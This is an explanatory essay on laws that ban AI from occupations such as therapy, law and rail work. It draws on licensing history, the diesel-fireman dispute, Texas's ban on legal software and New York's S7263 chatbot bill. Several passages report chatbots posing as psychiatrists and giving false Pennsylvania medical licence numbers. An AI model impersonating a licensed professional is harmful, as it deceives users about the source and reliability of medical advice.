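# Banning AI from particular occupations: whether the bans last, where the technology goes, and what they do to AI safety

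## What a ban on AI in an occupation is, and how to tell whether it works

A sector deployment ban forbids the use of a technology for a given kind of work but leaves its development and other uses legal. Governments, professional boards and unions increasingly seek such bans on artificial intelligence, in jobs as different as psychotherapy, legal advice and truck driving. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) counts seven American states with a ban for therapy by November 2026, including Illinois. Supporters usually say the bans protect the public from bad advice or dangerous machines, while opponents usually say they protect a profession's fees. Both motives can lie behind the same statute, and knowing the motive does not show whether the statute changes what people do.

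### Bans on use and other rules about AI

American state legislatures took up more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). Curl and Rozenshtein complain that the media call all of it "AI legislation", and propose sorting laws by the harm they address and by whom they bind, from chip makers through model developers to the firms that deploy an application. A sector deployment ban binds those near the end of that chain, such as the clinic or app that offers AI for the forbidden work. The model's developer may still improve it and sell it for other uses.

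A ban on development applies to the people who build AI. In October 2025 an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. A frontier safety law also applies to developers, but it lets them build AI if they meet certain conditions, and it is meant to reduce the risk of severe harm from the most capable models. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks.

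Under a human sign-off rule, AI may assist, but a licensed person has to approve the result. Thomson Reuters describes a similar policy on legal software, under which the regulator declines to prosecute providers that meet several conditions, including keeping a lawyer in the loop. A liability rule makes someone pay for harm. Holland & Knight's *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* describes a bill that would let people sue chatbot operators for damages over advice that only a licence holder may give. The bill would also forbid chatbots from giving that advice, so it combines a liability rule with a ban. A ban on AI-motivated layoffs protects jobs without restricting the technology. TechTarget's *Bans on AI layoffs* gives the example of an appellate court in Hangzhou, China, which ruled that employers may not cite AI as the reason for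 dismissing staff.

What counts as success depends on these differences. A human sign-off rule can work exactly as its drafters intended while AI use rises sharply, but the same rise under a sector deployment ban means the ban has failed to do what it was meant to do.

Some sector deployment bans are also protective bans, which shield the people who now do the work, often partly by design. It is hard to tell whether a ban was meant to protect these workers or only has that effect, because the law already restricts who may do many of these jobs.

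### How a licensing law can bar software

An occupational licence is state permission that a person must have to do a given job. A government agency awards it to an individual worker, not a firm, usually after an examination or other proof of competence (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025, *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*). State certification is weaker. It reserves a job title for people who have met the standard, but anyone may do the same tasks under another name. Registration mostly means that workers file their details with an agency. Only licensing can keep software out of an occupation, because it is the only one of the three that bars those without the credential from doing the work.

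Unauthorised practice means doing work that the law reserves for licence holders. Such a law need not mention technology. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) quotes the state's Medical Practice Act, which makes it unlawful for "any person" to practise medicine, or attempt to offer to, without a valid licence. Courts may stop unlicensed practice at the medical board's request, and the board need not show that anyone was harmed. Because the act bars everyone except licence holders, it covers a software company by default. The company's product cannot qualify for a licence, which the state grants to individual human beings.

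Pennsylvania used the act this way in May 2026, when it sued Character Technologies, the company behind the role-play site Character.AI. Investigators had found a chatbot character that presented itself as a psychiatrist and gave an invalid Pennsylvania licence number. Governor Josh Shapiro's administration asked for a court order to end the conduct immediately and called the suit the first of its kind announced by a governor.

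Operating from another state may not help a provider either. Law360's *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule* reports that a federal appeals court upheld New Jersey's requirement that out-of-state doctors get a New Jersey licence before consulting with patients there by telemedicine. That case concerned human doctors, but a chatbot company with servers in California would have trouble explaining why distance should matter more for its product than for a doctor.

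Licensing law still fits software poorly in places. Markovich (2026), in *From UPL to consumer protection, a framework for tech-enabled legal services*, argues that rules on the unauthorised practice of law suit people who represent others in court, and that applying them to software regulates whether a tool exists instead of how risky it is. A commentary on the New York bill, Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws*, objects to making courts pretend that a machine is a human lawyer. Pennsylvania's case was easy in one respect, because the chatbot claimed a licence it did not have. It is harder to decide whether a chatbot that disclaims any licence but then interprets a user's symptoms is giving information or professional advice.

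Bednarz, Byram and colleagues (2026), in *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies*, note that "the practice of law" has no accepted definition, although most American jurisdictions treat its unauthorised practice as both a civil and a criminal offence. Enforcement is rare and haphazard, and often starts with a complaint from a lawyer rather than a harmed customer. They nevertheless argue that the uncertainty deters developers, some of whom limit what their tools can do. If they are right, a licensing law can curb the use of software with hardly any prosecutions, and a count of court cases would badly understate its effect.

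### How far licensing reaches

In *Occupational Liberty and Licensing before the US Civil War*, Wright surveyed 15,000 statutes and found that before the war American governments required licences in the modern sense only from doctors, lawyers and ship pilots. Carollo and colleagues estimate that licensing laws covered about 6% of American workers in 1950 and cover more than 20% today. Part of the rise came from growth in jobs that already needed a licence, such as those in health care. But if states had stopped licensing new occupations in 1950, coverage would have reached only about 12%, so new laws account for roughly two-thirds of the increase.

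Surveys of workers give a similar figure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages* puts the share of employed people with a licence at 21.6%. The share varies widely by field, from 71.3% of healthcare practitioners and technical staff and 59.8% of people in legal occupations to 15.6% in transport and 6.4% in computing and mathematics. An AI company that wants to sell medical or legal services therefore has to deal with licensing law from the start, while one that sells programming tools is hardly affected by it.

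States almost never remove a licence requirement. Cramer and Nunn (2025), in *What new data tell us about the growth of occupational licensure*, report that from 1950 to 2020 an occupation with a licence requirement in one year still had it the next year 99.9% of the time. At that rate, about 95 of every 100 requirements would remain after fifty years. A ban on software that rests on an old licensing law therefore has a durable legal basis, regardless of how much people actually use the software.

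### Why states adopt licences

Economists offer two standard explanations for occupational licensing. The first is that it protects customers who cannot judge quality. A patient seldom knows whether a diagnosis is sound, even afterwards, so careless practitioners can undercut careful ones unless a licence sets a minimum standard. The second is that licensing protects the incomes of people already in the trade. It makes the trade harder to enter, which limits competition and raises pay, and new licensing laws commonly exempt at least some existing practitioners.

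Carollo and colleagues put both into one model. In it, a politician maximises *C* + *ψW*, where *C* is the support professional associations offer, *W* is social welfare and *ψ* is the weight the politician gives to welfare. If association members can meet a training requirement more cheaply than the average worker can, the politician sets it higher than is best for society, even where some requirement does good. The model also predicts more licensing where customers benefit from it, because better quality raises demand and so raises incumbents' pay. A plausible case for consumer protection is therefore no evidence that a profession is acting selflessly.

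To test this, they used the dates of licensing laws for more than 250 occupations between 1870 and 2020, coded by hand from the texts of state legislation. They then scored occupations on how serious an error would be, how complex the tasks are and how much contact with people the job involves. A language-processing model predicted these scores from written task descriptions, including those in government job dictionaries of 1939 and 1977. Asking workers directly could have biased the scores, since holding a licence may lead people to describe their job as dangerous.

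There is real evidence for the consumer-protection account. In 2020, a given state was about 7 percentage points more likely to regulate an occupation that scored one standard deviation higher on seriousness of error or on complexity, and 9 points more likely if it scored one standard deviation higher on personal contact. States also tended to regulate the riskier jobs first. Barbers and cosmetologists are the obvious exception, because they score below average on both risk and complexity but need a licence in every state studied.

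Incumbents' interests also affected when states regulated a trade. Before 1940, states where native workers faced more predicted competition from new immigrants regulated the trade sooner. The researchers predicted how many immigrants would enter each trade in each state from where earlier arrivals from the same country had settled and what jobs such immigrants held in other states. This avoids confusing the effect of competition with that of a local boom that draws in workers.

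The most direct evidence comes from the founding dates of 411 state professional associations in nine occupations. Within five years of a founding, the chance that the state regulated the occupation rose by about 20 percentage points. The researchers saw no divergence between states just before the foundings, and little change when a national association formed, which suggests that local lobbying was the cause. This does not fully rule out that practitioners founded associations when they sensed a law was within reach. There was no effect for civil engineers, whose national society at first opposed licensing.

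Whether licensing does good on balance is a separate question. Kleiner and Soltas studied occupations that some American states license and others do not. They found that customers' greater willingness to pay offset 80% of the rise in prices, so customers valued the licence, but by less than it added to the price. Workers and customers together lost about 12% of the surplus that the occupation creates. We can infer little from this estimate about surgeons, whom every state licenses. It also doesn't compare AI with a licensed human, or with the help available to people who can't afford a lawyer or therapist.

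### Measuring what a ban does

A ban produces durable slowing if, for at least five years, AI use in the covered work stays measurably lower than in comparable places without the ban. Five years is a working convention for comparing cases, not an established standard. A ban that people ignore does not qualify, even if it is never repealed.

Leakage is continued use inside the banned area through products, providers or routes that the ban does not cover. The most likely route for AI is through general-purpose models that serve many occupations at once, such as those behind the main chatbots. Enforcement against a single company can leave similar gaps. About a month after Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, a reporter tested ten other popular companion and role-play chatbots and found that chatbots on five sites still supplied false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania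 cracks down on AI*). The test showed that such chatbots were available but did not measure how many people relied on them.

Displacement is the movement of investment, testing or research because of a ban. It can go to another place, as when a truck company moves its trials across a state line, or to another sector, as when a maker of legal software turns to accounting. A company can also shift from selling products to research, for example by putting the engineers from a closed therapy app to work on the underlying model. That shift would add to capability development, which is the work of making AI systems able to do more, as distinct from putting existing systems to use. A company that moves for cheaper land has not been displaced, because the ban did not cause the move.

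The obvious way to judge a ban, comparing use after it with use before, goes wrong when a technology is spreading quickly. Take an invented state that bans AI from property valuation, and a similar neighbour that does not:

| | Valuations by AI before the ban | Five years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with the ban | 10% | 25% | +15 points |
| Neighbour without it | 12% | 60% | +48 points |

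The estimated effect of the ban is 15 − 48 = −33 points, because use rose by 15 points with the ban and the neighbour's figures suggest it would have risen by about 48 without it. The first row alone would make the ban look like a failure, since use more than doubled. It could just as easily make an ineffective ban look successful. Suppose use had fallen from 10% to 4% in the first state and from 12% to 5% in the second, perhaps because the product was bad. The ban would deserve no credit, since use fell about as much without one.

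This comparison assumes that the two states would have followed the same path without the ban. Leakage can make the ban look stronger than it is, if valuers in the first state paste their data into a general chatbot and the official count misses them. Displacement can also inflate the result. If companies shut out of the first state put their sales effort into the neighbour and lift its final figure from 50% to 60%, the comparison gives 33 points, of which 23 are the ban's effect on its own state and ten come from the extra sales in the neighbour. A ban that covers a whole country at once may leave no good neighbour to compare. Carollo and colleagues note a similar limit in research on licensing, where nobody can credibly estimate the effect of a licence on jobs that no state has ever licensed.

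Five years is also a long time in AI. Five years before December 2026, ChatGPT had not been released. A ban that took effect in 2025 cannot meet the test for durable slowing until 2030, and one that took effect in 2026 cannot meet it until 2031. The only evidence on these laws so far is early signs, such as whether providers withdraw, whether regulators bring cases and whether residents keep using general chatbots. Older disputes, over genetically modified crops and firemen on diesel locomotives, have longer records but are less closely analogous. The other cases are legal software, automated eye tests, AI therapy and driverless heavy trucks.

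For each of the six, the first question is whether the ban kept use low for years, and why or why not. The second is whether development of the technology moved elsewhere. The third is whether such bans help or hinder frontier safety laws, for instance by building political support for them or using up the attention and goodwill they need.

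## Firemen on diesel locomotives in the United States

A steam locomotive needed an engineer to drive it and a fireman to feed the fire and tend the boiler. Diesels have no fire to feed, but American railroads kept firemen on nearly all of them until 1964 and still employed thousands of firemen in 1985. The rules behind this were not strictly sector deployment bans, because railroads could run as many diesels as they liked if they kept firemen on them. The case therefore shows what happens when a rule protects a job without banning the machine.

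### How the job outlasted steam

Some railroads ran electric locomotives without firemen as early as 1910 and did the same with diesels in rail yards in the 1920s, according to Emergency Board No. 208 (1985), one of the panels that presidents appointed to investigate rail disputes. The firemen's union, the Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen, then won agreements from individual railroads, at least once by threatening to strike. It proposed a national rule in October 1936. In February 1937 most railroads accepted the National Diesel Agreement, which required a fireman on almost every diesel except light yard engines.

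Signing cost the railroads very little because they had only 218 diesels in service that year, against 43,624 steam locomotives. They later complained that only nine railroads had sat on the committee that negotiated the agreement, and that six of those owned no diesels. The cost grew as diesels replaced steam, a change that was complete by about 1959.

In May 1950 the union struck selected railroads for six days to get a second fireman on diesels that hauled trains between yards. The agreement that followed changed the first one only slightly, according to Emergency Board No. 177 (1970), and it kept the original fireman aboard.

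### From the railroads' demand to an act of Congress

In 1956 the railroads first proposed ending the rule, but they dropped the proposal in return for a three-year truce on wage demands. On 2 November 1959 they tried again, demanding an unrestricted right to decide when a diesel needed a fireman. The dispute concerned freight trains and yards; the railroads accepted that the fireman should stay on passenger trains, where only two men rode in the cab.

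Both sides agreed to put the matter to a Presidential Railroad Commission, which Dwight Eisenhower set up in November 1960 with five members from the railroads, five from the unions and five from the public. After 96 days of hearings, it concluded in February 1962 that the rules forced railroads to employ thousands of firemen who were not essential to safety or efficiency. A Canadian royal commission had already concluded the same about freight and yard diesels, and the firemen's union had then let Canadian railroads run trains without firemen. The American commission proposed that railroads hire no new firemen for this work, keep those with ten years' service, and pay off the rest. A man with five years' service would have drawn 60% of his former pay for 36 months. The railroads accepted the report and the unions rejected it.

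In March 1963 the Supreme Court ruled that the two sides had exhausted the usual legal procedures. This left the railroads free to impose new rules and the unions free to strike, unless the president appointed another panel. John F. Kennedy did so, and Emergency Board No. 154 (1963) found the parties closer together than their public arguments suggested. The railroads conceded that most of a fireman's work on a freight diesel was necessary, including watching the left side of the track, passing signals to the engineer and dealing with engine faults, but they thought other crew members could do it. The unions implied that a significant number of daytime jobs in yards and on branch lines could be cut. The two sides disagreed mainly over whether a freight cab needed two people or three, and how many exceptions to allow.

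The gap was still too wide to close by negotiation. The unions turned down arbitration by Supreme Court Justice Arthur Goldberg, and a national strike was days away when Congress passed Public Law 88-108 on 28 August 1963. The act sent the question to a board of seven members, two from each side and three neutral, whose decision would bind both sides for at most two years. Time called it the first arbitration that Congress had ever imposed in peacetime.

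### What Arbitration Board 282 allowed

The board's award of 26 November 1963 allowed railroads to eliminate 90% of firemen's posts in freight and yard service and let the union choose which 10% to keep in each district. Both union members of the board dissented, The Harvard Crimson (1963) reported. At the time, an estimated 30,000 to 33,000 jobs were at stake.

The award gave the strongest protection to the men who had served longest. A regular fireman with more than ten years' service could stay until he retired or resigned. One with two to ten years could also stay, but the railroad could move him to a comparable job, with his earnings guaranteed for five years. Those with two years or less left with severance pay. Men who had not worked in the previous two years generally got nothing.

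Railroads cut about 18,000 posts while the award was in force, roughly 60% of those it covered. They paid about $36 million in separation benefits and found comparable jobs for 1,200 men, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen v. Akron & Barberton Belt Railroad Company* (1967). The job guarantees are probably much of the reason the railroads didn't cut the full 90% that the award allowed.

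The separation payments come to about $2,000 for each post removed. The railroads told Emergency Board No. 177 that they had saved over $1 billion in the six years after the award, so the payments were less than 4% of the savings. The payments figure leaves out the wages of men whom the railroads kept on only because of the guarantees, and the savings figure comes from a party to the dispute. But the gap is so large that the railroads could have paid the departing firemen much more and still saved money.

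The award lapsed on 31 March 1966. The union argued that the old diesel agreement was back in force, and struck twelve railroads until a court stopped it three days later. In 1967 the D.C. Circuit held that the award had created a "new plateau" of work rules that would last until the parties changed them through the normal bargaining procedure. The railroads kept the cuts they had made but could make no more under the award.

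### Full-crew laws and the evidence on safety

Besides the union agreement, full-crew laws in several states protected firemen's jobs by setting a minimum number of workers for a train. Arkansas passed one in 1907 that required an engineer, a fireman, a conductor and three brakemen on freight trains of more than 25 cars, and another in 1913 for work in city yards. These laws were older than diesel locomotives, just as the medical practice acts that states now apply to chatbots are older than chatbots. A railroad spokesman told Congress in 1963 that full-crew laws in 13 states protected 25.9% of firemen's posts in freight and yard service.

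The railroads argued that the 1963 act had overridden such laws, but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers v. Chicago, Rock Island & Pacific Railroad Co* (1966). The justices reasoned that Congress had meant to settle a bargaining dispute, and that there was nothing to bargain over in states where full-crew laws set crew sizes.

A second case concerned whether the Arkansas laws still improved safety. The state and the unions said that a fireman kept lookout, relieved an engineer who fell ill and made repairs while the train was moving. They added that longer, faster trains and heavier road traffic at crossings had made the work more dangerous since the days of steam. Railroad employees described accidents that a fireman had helped prevent. The railroads answered that other crew members could do everything the fireman did. A lower court sided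 with the railroads, although it admitted that the statistics were "not entirely satisfactory either way". Accidents had risen between 1964 and 1966, while crews were shrinking, but they had also been rising before the award.

In 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling and upheld the laws. In an opinion by Hugo Black, the Court held that legislatures, not the lower court, should weigh the value of extra safety against the railroads' costs. The Court did not resolve whether firemen prevented accidents. A rise in accidents after crews shrank is weak evidence on its own. Comparing accident trends in the 13 full-crew states with those in states where railroads had removed firemen would have been more informative, but the opinion includes no such comparison.

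Arbitration Board 282 rejected the charge that firemen did no useful work, but found that freight trains rarely needed one as a lookout because the head brakeman usually rode in the cab. It was more concerned about yard engines, where an engineer might collapse with nobody to take over. It required railroads to fit a yard engine with a dead-man control, which stops the engine if the engineer lets go, before running it without a fireman. The D.C. Circuit's *Bhd. of Locomotive Firemen & Enginemen v. Bangor & Aroostook R.R.* (1969) traces this condition back to the presidential commission. The condition addressed the danger of an engineer collapsing without making railroads pay a second man on every engine.

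By 1970 the union had new evidence, including medical testimony on the strain of driving alone and econometric charts that linked higher accident rates to the loss of firemen. The railroads offered rebuttals, and the union's evidence did not persuade Emergency Board No. 177. The board noted that the neutral members of every earlier panel had found firemen unnecessary on freight and yard diesels except in rare conditions. The panels' agreement carries somewhat less weight because, by the board's own account, most of the evidence repeated what earlier panels had heard.

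### Attrition and the settlement of 1972

In January 1969 the firemen's union merged with three others, including the main brakemen's union, to form the United Transportation Union. Giving the fireman's tasks to a brakeman no longer meant taking work from one union and handing it to another, so a mediator could now suggest a single job that combined both roles.

Talks broke down over a side issue, the use of portable radios, and the union struck three railroads on 7 July 1970. Richard Nixon appointed Emergency Board No. 177 the same day. About 20,000 firemen were still at work, including those on passenger trains, and the union wanted most of the 18,000 lost jobs back. The railroads said that firemen had cost them $179 million in 1969 and that restoring the 18,000 jobs would have added $233 million, together about two-thirds of the industry's net operating income. That works out to about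 $9,000 a year for each existing fireman but nearly $13,000 for each restored one. The board did not explain the difference, and the larger figure is somewhat suspect.

The board recommended that railroads hire no more firemen, dismiss none of those they had, and let the job disappear as people retired or moved to other work. It also wanted the union to stop opposing the repeal of full-crew laws.

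The two sides signed the Manning Agreement on 19 July 1972. It made firemen trainee engineers, though it is often remembered as the end of their job. This answered the union's complaint that the cuts had left railroads short of engineers. The United Transportation Union's *Mediation Agreement* (1972), as amended in 1978, covers meals and lodging for firemen who attended classes away from home. Each railroad had to keep enough firemen for passenger trains, for moving locomotives around depots and for training, but did not have to use one on any freight or yard job.

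The Los Angeles Times' *White House Panel Finds Railroad Firemen’s Jobs Are a Thing of the Past* reported that about 5,000 firemen's jobs remained in 1985. A national settlement that June would have sent their elimination to arbitration if further talks failed. The union's committees for conductors, brakemen and other crafts all voted in favour, but the firemen's committees rejected it by 46 to 43. Emergency Board No. 208 then recommended attrition again. It said the union had kept these jobs for 22 years after arbitrators found them unnecessary, and called this a tribute to the union's bargaining.

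The vote shows that ending a protective rule by attrition can spare every current worker and still leave their union without members. The firemen's more immediate worry in 1985 was that nobody could tell them what job and income protection an arbitrator would grant.

### What the rule slowed

Diesels went from about 0.5% of American locomotives in 1937 to practically all of them some 22 years later. The fireman rule was in force the whole time and did not durably slow the technology. Railroads might have switched even faster if each diesel had also saved a fireman's wage, but the rule covered the whole country, so there is no region without it to compare. They evidently found diesels worth buying without that saving. The same kind of rule could slow a technology far more if its main attraction is the wage it saves, as with a driverless truck.

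The rule delayed the savings in labour. Large cuts began only in 1964, about five years after the last steam engines had gone and more than 25 years after the first diesels came under the agreement. Full-crew laws and job guarantees delayed part of the savings even longer. By the railroads' own figures, the cuts saved an average of about $170 million a year, which is roughly what each year of delay cost them. That figure overstates the loss to the country, because much of the money went to firemen as wages.

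Locomotive makers also had little reason to move diesel production abroad or into another industry, because they never lost their American customers.

### The two-person crew rule

Railroads later cut other crew members. The Los Angeles Times' *Railroad Union Agrees to Smaller Crews* (1991) describes a deal at Burlington Northern, which then operated the country's largest rail system. The deal removed the last brakeman from some trains, leaving a conductor and an engineer. The argument today is about cutting crews from two people to one.

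In 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration, the national safety regulator, issued a rule requiring at least two crew members on a train unless one would be at least as safe (Eleventh Circuit, 2026). A railroad can ask the regulator for "special approval" to use fewer (Yale Journal on Regulation). Approval may be hard to get, as a trade editor quoted in Luczak's *USDOT Calls on Appeals Court to Reject Petitions* says the rule makes one-person trains "extremely difficult, if not impossible". The railroads told the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, that their labour costs would surge (Chiem, 2024, *Railroads Ask 11th Circ. To Void New Train Crew Size Rule*).

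On 11 August 2026 the court rejected the railroads' challenge by two votes to one, leaving the rule in force. The Biden administration had issued the rule, and the Trump administration defended it in court. BLET, the engineers' union, publicly thanked the Trump administration for doing so. Because the rule has support from both parties, it is unlikely to disappear soon.

There is still little evidence on whether one-person trains have more accidents. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* argues that one-person trains have run safely and that no substantial data show a need for two people. Even if that is right, a lack of data does not show that one person is as safe as two. The rule also makes better data harder to get, because it leaves very few one-person trains to collect accident records from.

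## Legal advice by software, from Texas in 1999 to New York in 2026

In 1999 a federal court in Texas banned a consumer program called Quicken Family Lawyer because it did work that Texas reserves for lawyers. Unlike the fireman rule, which let railroads buy as many diesels as they liked, this ban applied to the product itself. It lasted less than six months. More recently, legislators in New York, Virginia and New Hampshire have proposed much wider bans for AI, but none has become law.

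### A program that wrote wills

Parsons Technology, an Iowa company, sold Quicken Family Lawyer to people who wanted a will, a lease or a simple contract without paying a lawyer. The program interviewed the user, chose one of about 100 forms based on the answers and filled it in. Arthur Miller, a Harvard law professor, guided users through the steps, according to Government Technology's *Lassoing Legal Software*.

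The Texas Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee, whose members the state's supreme court appoints, sued Parsons. State law defined the practice of law to include any service that needs legal skill, "such as preparing a will", where the document's legal effect must be carefully determined. On 22 January 1999 Judge Barefoot Sanders ruled that selling Quicken Family Lawyer in Texas met this definition, and he later permanently barred Parsons from selling two versions of it there. The program chose a form and fitted the text to the user's circumstances, which is much closer to what a lawyer does for a client than a book of blank forms that readers must choose from and complete themselves.

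Sanders also had a Texas precedent to follow. In 1992 an appeals court in Dallas had held that even a printed manual on wills was unauthorised practice, because its author was not a lawyer. The House Research Organization's *Exemptions for legal self-help materials from law practice definition* (1999) explains that the court did not consider free speech because the author had waived any free-speech argument. By the time of the Parsons ruling, the committee was also investigating Nolo Press, a Californian publisher of self-help law books, and Nolo had gone to court to challenge this.

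The committee would not say who had complained about Quicken Family Lawyer, and it produced no one the program had harmed. Mark Ticer, who led its Dallas branch, denied that lawyers were protecting their fees. He pointed out that Parsons had a financial interest too, since it had earned between $2 million and $10 million in Texas the year before.

### The case in the Texas House

A state representative had meanwhile introduced H.B. 1507, a bill to exclude self-help books, forms, websites and software from the definition of legal practice if they carried a warning. The House licensing committee voted 6–0 in favor. Parsons and a subsidiary of the tax firm H&R Block sent witnesses to support the bill, and the State Bar of Texas sent one who took neither side.

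The House Research Organization, which prepares neutral briefings for legislators, set out the arguments in April 1999. Supporters said that a ban on self-help material restricted speech because of its content, and that courts would strike it down if the legislature didn't act. They argued that many legal problems were too simple to justify a lawyer's bill, and that nobody had documented a consumer complaint about self-help materials, while complaints against licensed lawyers were common. They called enforcement arbitrary because there were too many such products to police and the committee went after only the best known. They also said that Texans could order the software from another state, so the ban would cost local shops sales without keeping the program out.

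Opponents answered that software had gone beyond publishing. They said a "cyber lawyer" that weighs a customer's facts and gives an opinion should need the same licence as a human one. They also warned that even if the big publishers were accurate, smaller ones could follow with bad advice, and that a program written for the whole country might miss the peculiarities of Texas law. Their best argument was that a client with an incompetent lawyer can go to the courts or the State Bar, while someone misled by a program has no recourse.

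Other critics thought the warning too weak. The April draft required products to indicate clearly that no Texas lawyer had prepared them, but it was unclear what a publisher should print if one had helped. The enacted version instead required products to state "clearly and conspicuously" that they were no substitute for a lawyer's advice, which applied whether or not a lawyer had helped. Legislators also made the law take effect immediately instead of in September.

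Governor George W. Bush signed the bill in June. On 29 June the Fifth Circuit appeals court lifted the injunction and set aside the judgment in a ruling of barely two pages, *The Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology Inc* (1999). The ruling relied on the new statute and did not decide whether Sanders had read the old one correctly or whether the ban had violated free speech.

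The ban was too brief to count as durable slowing. It probably had little effect even while it lasted, because a Texan could easily buy the program by post, though there are no sales figures to confirm this. Parsons also had little reason to move its programmers, who could keep serving the rest of the country from Iowa. The later comparison of cases addresses why Texas gave way within months while South Carolina has kept its restriction on automated eye tests.

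### LegalZoom, Upsolve and DoNotPay

Legal software then moved from discs to websites, where it met the same objection. LegalZoom prepares documents such as trademark filings from customers' answers to online questions. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) lists four disputes over whether this is unauthorised practice of law. Missouri customers sued in 2011, and after the court refused to dismiss their case, LegalZoom compensated them and changed its business model. In 2015 the North Carolina State Bar obtained a consent judgment (a settlement that a court can enforce) that set conditions on the company's work. Trademark lawyers in California sued in 2017, and a New Jersey customer brought a class action in 2024.

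Curl and colleagues see this history as an example of licensing law deterring new services. It is an odd example, because LegalZoom was still in business after 13 years of lawsuits. Licensing law may be a stronger deterrent for organisations that can't treat settlements as a running cost.

New York lets people answer a debt collector's lawsuit by ticking boxes on a form, but one of the questions is whether they want to invoke "laches", the defence that the other side waited too long to sue. More than 70% of people sued over debts never respond and so lose by default, even though many of the claims have no merit. Upsolve, a nonprofit, trained volunteers to help people with the form. Fearing prosecution, it asked a federal court to protect them on free-speech grounds. It won an injunction, but an appeals court overturned it because the judge had applied the wrong constitutional test. A chatbot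 could explain the form for almost nothing, but its provider would face the same legal risk as the volunteers.

The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, brought a false-advertising case against DoNotPay, a subscription service that had called itself "the world's first robot lawyer". In 2024 the agency alleged that the company had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop making such claims without evidence. Because the case did not concern licensing, the company could keep selling legal help by software if it described the product truthfully, which was much the same condition Texas had set in 1999.

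### What New York's S7263 would have banned

The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 7263* (2025), known as S7263, took the opposite approach. Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced it in April 2025. The original version would have forbidden the "proprietor" of a chatbot to let it give any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would be unlawful "if taken by a natural person", even with truthful labelling.

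To apply this test, a court would suppose that a human had said what the chatbot told the user. If the human would have committed the crime of practising a listed profession without a licence, or broken the separate law on practising as a lawyer, the proprietor would be liable. The bill did not say whether the imagined human holds a licence. Presumably they do not, since otherwise the test would cover almost nothing, but that reading created a problem for licensed professionals who use AI. The Business Council of New York State's *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* warned that the ban could cover a doctor who drafts clinical notes with an AI assistant, or a lawyer who analyses cases with one.

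The bill also did not define "substantive". If a tenant asks how much notice a landlord must give, a chatbot that recites the general rule is probably supplying information. But if it reads her landlord's letter, tells her the notice is defective and drafts her reply to the court, it is doing something that would put an unlicensed human in real danger of prosecution. Many questions fall between these two cases, and S7263 would have left courts to sort them using definitions of legal practice that were already unclear.

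Besides law, the ban covered professions licensed under 13 articles of New York's education law, including medicine, dentistry, nursing, pharmacy, psychology, social work, veterinary medicine, engineering and architecture. The law firm Dechert noted that it was broader than laws in Nevada, Illinois and Tennessee.

A proprietor was anyone who "owns, operates or deploys" a chatbot that interacts with users, including a government body. The definition left out developers that license their technology to someone else. If a housing charity put a chatbot on its website using a model from OpenAI, the charity, not OpenAI, would be liable. But OpenAI would be the proprietor of ChatGPT, because it runs ChatGPT itself. The bill therefore covered the general-purpose models through which most leakage would otherwise occur, while leaving companies free to develop them. It could do little about people who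 run a free model on their own computers, since they would be both proprietor and user.

Under the bill, a proprietor could not escape liability merely by telling users that they were talking to a machine. This is sensible, since small print should not excuse a chatbot that calls itself a doctor. The Business Council of New York State objected that the bill would also punish the proprietor of a chatbot that says it is an AI, denies being a lawyer and then gives honest legal information. Texas had made software legal if it was clearly labeled, while New York would have required a notice without giving the proprietor any protection in return. This is a little surprising, because supporters of the Texas exemption had named New York among six states that already protected publishers of self-help materials.

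Finally, anyone harmed could sue for actual damages, and could also recover legal costs if the violation was wilful. This answered the Texan complaint that users of bad software had no remedy. It also meant that a user who received good advice would have no damages to sue for, even though the bill forbade the advice. In *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, the law firm Perkins Coie expected proprietors to restrict or abandon legal and health chatbots to avoid lawsuits. The firm advises such companies, but its forecast is plausible because a proprietor can't know beforehand which answers will cause a loss.

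### How the New York bill shrank and died

Gonzalez described a much narrower law than the one she had drafted. In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (Gonzalez, 2026), she cited chatbots that had given users false medical licence numbers, and said people could still get general information and advice if the chatbot did not present it as coming from a licensed professional. The bill's text contained no such condition. The commentary in Bloomberg Government acknowledged that a chatbot with an invented bar number was a real problem but criticised the bill for going far beyond it.

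Lawyers were not united behind the broad version either. In the New York State Bar Association's *Memorandum in Support* (2026), its committee on AI backed the bill but had "significant concerns" about covering so many professions at once. The committee wanted legislators to take up one profession at a time, starting where public health, safety or constitutional rights were most at stake, and cited other states' laws on mental health. This request suggests that the committee was not only trying to protect lawyers' fees, though a lawyer could argue that legal advice should be among the first professions covered.

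The Senate's internet and technology committee approved the bill by six votes to none, StateScoop reported, and on 4 March 2026 it advanced to its third reading, the last stage before a floor vote. Its sponsors rewrote it on 26 May. The new version, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 7263-A* (2025), forbade operators only to "knowingly permit" a chatbot to impersonate a licensed professional, real or fictitious. It replaced private lawsuits with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which the attorney general could seek, and gave operators a defence if a user had deliberately got round their safeguards.

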